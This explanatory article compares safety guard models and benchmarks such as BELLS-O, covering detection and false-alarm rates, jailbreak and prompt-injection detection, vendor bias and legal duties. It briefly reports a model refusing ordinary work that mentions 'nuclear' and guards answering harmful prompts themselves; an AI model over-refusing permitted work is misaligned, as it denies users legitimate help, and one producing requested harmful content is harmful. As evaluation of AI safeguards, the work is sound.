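The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of items. Harsh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that detection should come first because a missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That is a reasonable priority, but no pharmacy could use a guard that blocked nearly half of its harmless questions. A pharmacy would probably see fewer false alarms, because the benchmark counts any text that Google scored 0.5 or lower as harmless, and many of those texts must have been close to that cutoff.

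Calvi and colleagues averaged the scores from the two ways of counting, which gave the larger Qwen3Guard an F1 score of 84.0%, just behind the 84.9% for Mistral's Shieldstral. If the two scores were at least 1.8 points apart, the higher one would have matched or beaten Shieldstral's.

### How the tester words the question

A guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard needs a written policy, so its score partly reflects how well the tester wrote one. Harsh and colleagues wrote a policy for each category of harm. Calvi and colleagues ran the model at its highest reasoning level, which many deployers would find too slow for a live chatbot. Harsh and colleagues gave GuardReasoner a simplified prompt that asked for a one-word verdict, although its developers had trained it to reason first. Its 51.1% detection rate may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs when used as intended.

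In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) measured the effect of prompt wording directly by running five guards with seven prompt templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while the smaller ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. This sensitivity to wording could help explain why ShieldGemma caught about 45% of harmful texts in both Young's and Domyn's tests but only 18% in BELLS-O.

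General-purpose models are also sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on four of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.5% of the time with the shortest prompt and 84.5% with either of the longer ones. GPT-5.2 did best with the shortest prompt, at 93.9%, and fell to 86.1% with one of the longer ones. The researchers gave every general-purpose model the shortest prompt, which treats them all alike but lowers Claude's score by about ten points. A deployer choosing between the two has reason to try several prompts with each before trusting the ranking.

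### How BELLS-O works

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit. The researchers built four datasets of their own.

| Dataset | Items | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,400 | 100 in each of 11 categories of harm, and 300 harmless ones |
| Answers | 1,300 | A model's answers to the requests, without the hate speech category |
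| Disguised requests | 6,406 | 720 of the requests, rewritten with 13 jailbreak techniques |
| Layered disguises | 9,069 | 11 requests, wrapped in up to 843 combinations of techniques |

The researchers also used four public datasets for jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most categories, they wrote 30% of the harmful requests by hand, took 40% from existing collections and generated 30% with a language model. They repeated the content moderation tests five times and published margins of error.

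In content moderation, Qwen3Guard caught the largest number of harmful requests, but neither OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nor Mistral's Ministral 3B was significantly worse. When the answers were included, five supervisors scored between 94.3% and 96.1%.

Generalist supervisors did better than dedicated detectors on jailbreaks. The typical dedicated detector flagged 50.4% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 14.2% for the typical generalist, and the generalists also had higher median detection rates on three of the four datasets. Newer and larger generalists mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests, down from 25.6% for version 4.5, while its detection rate hardly changed.

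Prompt injection was the exception: PIGuard, the guard from a university in St. Louis, caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while the best generalist caught 69.2%. The researchers had asked the generalists to look for harm rather than injected instructions, so a better prompt might close some of that gap.

The set of harmless requests is the weakest part of the design. The researchers chose only clear cases, and most of the leading supervisors flagged almost none of them. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300, but with so few requests, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, a pharmacy that receives 5,000 harmless questions a day would get 65 false alarms daily. In Young's test, the same guard wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless prompts.

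Waibl and colleagues also left out AI agents, real customer traffic and attacks that unfold over several messages. A high score in BELLS-O means a guard handles clear-cut single messages well. Many guards don't do even this well, so the test is a useful first filter for a buyer.

### A test written in a guard's own accent

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B, one of the smallest generalist models, unexpectedly caught about 97% of the harmful requests and beat every other supervisor by a wide margin. The researchers became suspicious because they had generated part of the dataset with an uncensored version of another Mistral model.

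They suspected a generator fingerprint, a pattern in one model's writing that related models can detect. To remove it, they had a model from outside the test paraphrase the 380 generated harmful requests. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other supervisor's score changed much. If paraphrasing had simply made the requests harder to recognise, the other supervisors' detection rates should have fallen too.

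Three per cent of the 1,100 harmful requests is about 33. If the changes were all among the 380 paraphrased requests, Ministral's detection rate on those fell by about nine points. A benchmark made entirely of generated text could have given Ministral a much bigger advantage.

The dataset of answers is that kind of benchmark. The same Mistral-based model wrote all of the answers, and Ministral ranks first on them even after paraphrasing. For the requests, the researchers compared generated text with text from other sources and found no leftover advantage for Mistral's models. They couldn't run a similar check on the answers because they had no human-written ones. Ministral leads Qwen3Guard by only 0.3 points on the answers, so a deployer can ignore this lead.

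Testers will keep using generated text because it is cheap and nobody wants to write hundreds of requests about harming children. They can at least report which model wrote the test, and either leave related models out of the ranking or show that those models gained no advantage.

### When the vendor runs the test

Fingerprints can accidentally give a guard an advantage. A company also has a reason to favour its own product, and two of the five comparisons below come from companies that tested their own.

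| Comparison | Who ran it | Did the tester make any of the guards? |
|---|---|---|
| BELLS-O | CeSIA | No |
| Domyn's benchmark | Domyn | No |
| Young's test | University of Nevada, Las Vegas | No |
| *Shieldstral* | Mistral | Yes, and its guard shares first place on text |
| AI Guardrails Index | Guardrails AI | Yes, and its guards lead most categories |

Guardrails AI published its index in 2025. According to Waibl and colleagues, it covers 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and mentions of a client's competitors, and is one of the few earlier comparisons to report speed. The company's own products rank first in most of the categories. Even if the results are accurate, they could mislead a buyer, because a company naturally tests for the problems it has worked hardest to solve.

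Mistral's comparison uses 13 public text benchmarks, several of which come from other guard developers, including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute. That makes it harder for Mistral to bias the result, but Shieldstral still had an advantage. Mistral trained it on 45.2 million examples from public datasets, with instructions matched to how strict each dataset's labels were. Although Calvi and colleagues kept the test items out of the training data, a guard can learn how a dataset's annotators label content from its other examples, and then do well on items it hasn't seen.

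Mistral also built a test of how well guards apply policies they were not trained on, and to its credit published it even though its own guard, Shieldstral, did not win. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1 score, 94.1%, while a new NVIDIA guard scored 91.8% and Shieldstral 91.3%, The Decoder reports.

That test suits guards that accept a written question, and other guards' scores are hard to interpret. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 score of 90.3% on hacking but 2.9% on "system attacks", the broader category that contains hacking and malware. The guard can detect hacking, so the low score probably comes from fitting its fixed categories to Mistral's question.

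Outsiders can't always test the guards that companies keep closed. Young left out OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's classifiers because the terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Waibl and colleagues did test OpenAI's service, as well as Microsoft's and Lakera's. Still, a company that can forbid attacks on its guard can influence who evaluates it.

Users can still see some of a closed guard's behaviour. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 passed 8% to 9% of tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist also complained that the model was unusable for work that often involves the word "nuclear". These observations did not require Anthropic's cooperation, but they don't give a false-positive rate, because some of the diverted tasks may have been harmful.

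### Prompts the guards may not have seen before

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that guard developers can download them and may have trained their guards on the prompts a tester uses or on similar ones.

In November 2025, Young tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard was right about 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for an older Granite Guardian with 5 billion parameters, but that guard was right about only 56.2% of the public prompts.

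Some of the drops reflect a change in the mix of prompts rather than worse detection of harm. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were, so a guard that lets most prompts through would lose accuracy on the new set even if it spotted harm just as well. Young's figures imply that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported 26-point drop comes mainly from the change in mix. Qwen3Guard did get worse at spotting harm, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but no more than 36% of the harmful new ones.

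Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, but says he can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Many presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, and the guards together were wrong about 96.8% of those with a business framing. In one of his examples, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. An honest vendor might ask the same thing, and a guard given only this message can't distinguish the two. Some of the guards' "misses" may therefore be sensible verdicts.

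A sample of 145 prompts is small. Young also reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but his counts for the five sources add up to 1,545.

Mistral's experiments offer some independent support for his main point. An early version of Shieldstral, trained only on public data, had an F1 score of 88.5% on a familiar benchmark. On Mistral's policies, which were unfamiliar to it, it scored 61.1% and caught only 46.0% of the violations. Training on data similar to the benchmark was enough to make the guard look better than it would be on new rules, even though no test items had leaked into its training.

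In Young's test, some guards also responded to prompts as a chatbot would, a failure that a detection rate would hide. NVIDIA's guard did this for 13.6% of the prompts, and the older Granite Guardian did so for 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the harmful content the user had asked for. Customers never see what the guard writes, so the practical risk is again that the software finds no verdict. A deployer can check for this by reading a few hundred raw replies before launch.

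### Legal duties fall on the model's developer

None of these testers had to run their tests, and a guard's developer can usually ignore the results. Legal duties apply instead to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of rules, one European and one Californian. Both rely on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks.

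| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | SB-53 |
| Who has the duty | Developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks | Large frontier developers |
| What the rules ask for | Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | Developers publish a framework, which also covers their internal use of models |

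A developer can sign the European code to show that it complies with the AI Act. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation.

In these frameworks, guards are one safeguard among several. Stelling and colleagues list filters on inputs and outputs as "deployment measures", alongside monitoring and further training of the model. Anthropic would describe its classifiers under that heading. But the duty to write a framework comes from developing the main model, so a company that sells only a guard would not have to write one. Together AI would not have to write one for hosting Llama Guard 4, nor would the pharmacy for using it. Meta could have duties because of its largest models, but not because it published a guard.

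The European code can still affect which guard a developer chooses. It names four systemic risks, and Waibl and colleagues included three of them in BELLS-O: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They left out the fourth, loss of control over AI, because a test of supervisors can't measure it. A developer could use the scores as part of its evidence that a filter covers the other three. On average, the supervisors caught 90.5% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, 85.9% of those about cyberattacks and 74.4% of those about manipulation. Llama Guard 4 caught 77.4%, 86.0% and 50.0%, so a developer that relied on it would have to explain its below-average scores on weapons and manipulation.

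Those figures would be weak evidence about weapons in particular. The test uses plain requests that a layperson might type, and the researchers say they lack the expertise to check whether the harmful answers are accurate. A specialist who asks for one technical step at a time would be a much harder case.

Companies choose what to promise in their frameworks, which limits what readers can learn about a guard from them. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They want each framework to tie a level of danger to a level of protection. For example, a company could commit to having a guard that catches a stated share of weapons requests once its model can help with them. An outside tester could then check whether the guard met the target.

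Most of the frameworks were much vaguer than that. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Companies often promised to develop safeguards later, or to act "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who would be the first to notice if a guard was missing its target. The scores cover what companies wrote down in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

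California's fine may even discourage precise promises, because regulators can much more easily hold a developer to a commitment to catch 95% of weapons requests than to a promise of "appropriate" filters.
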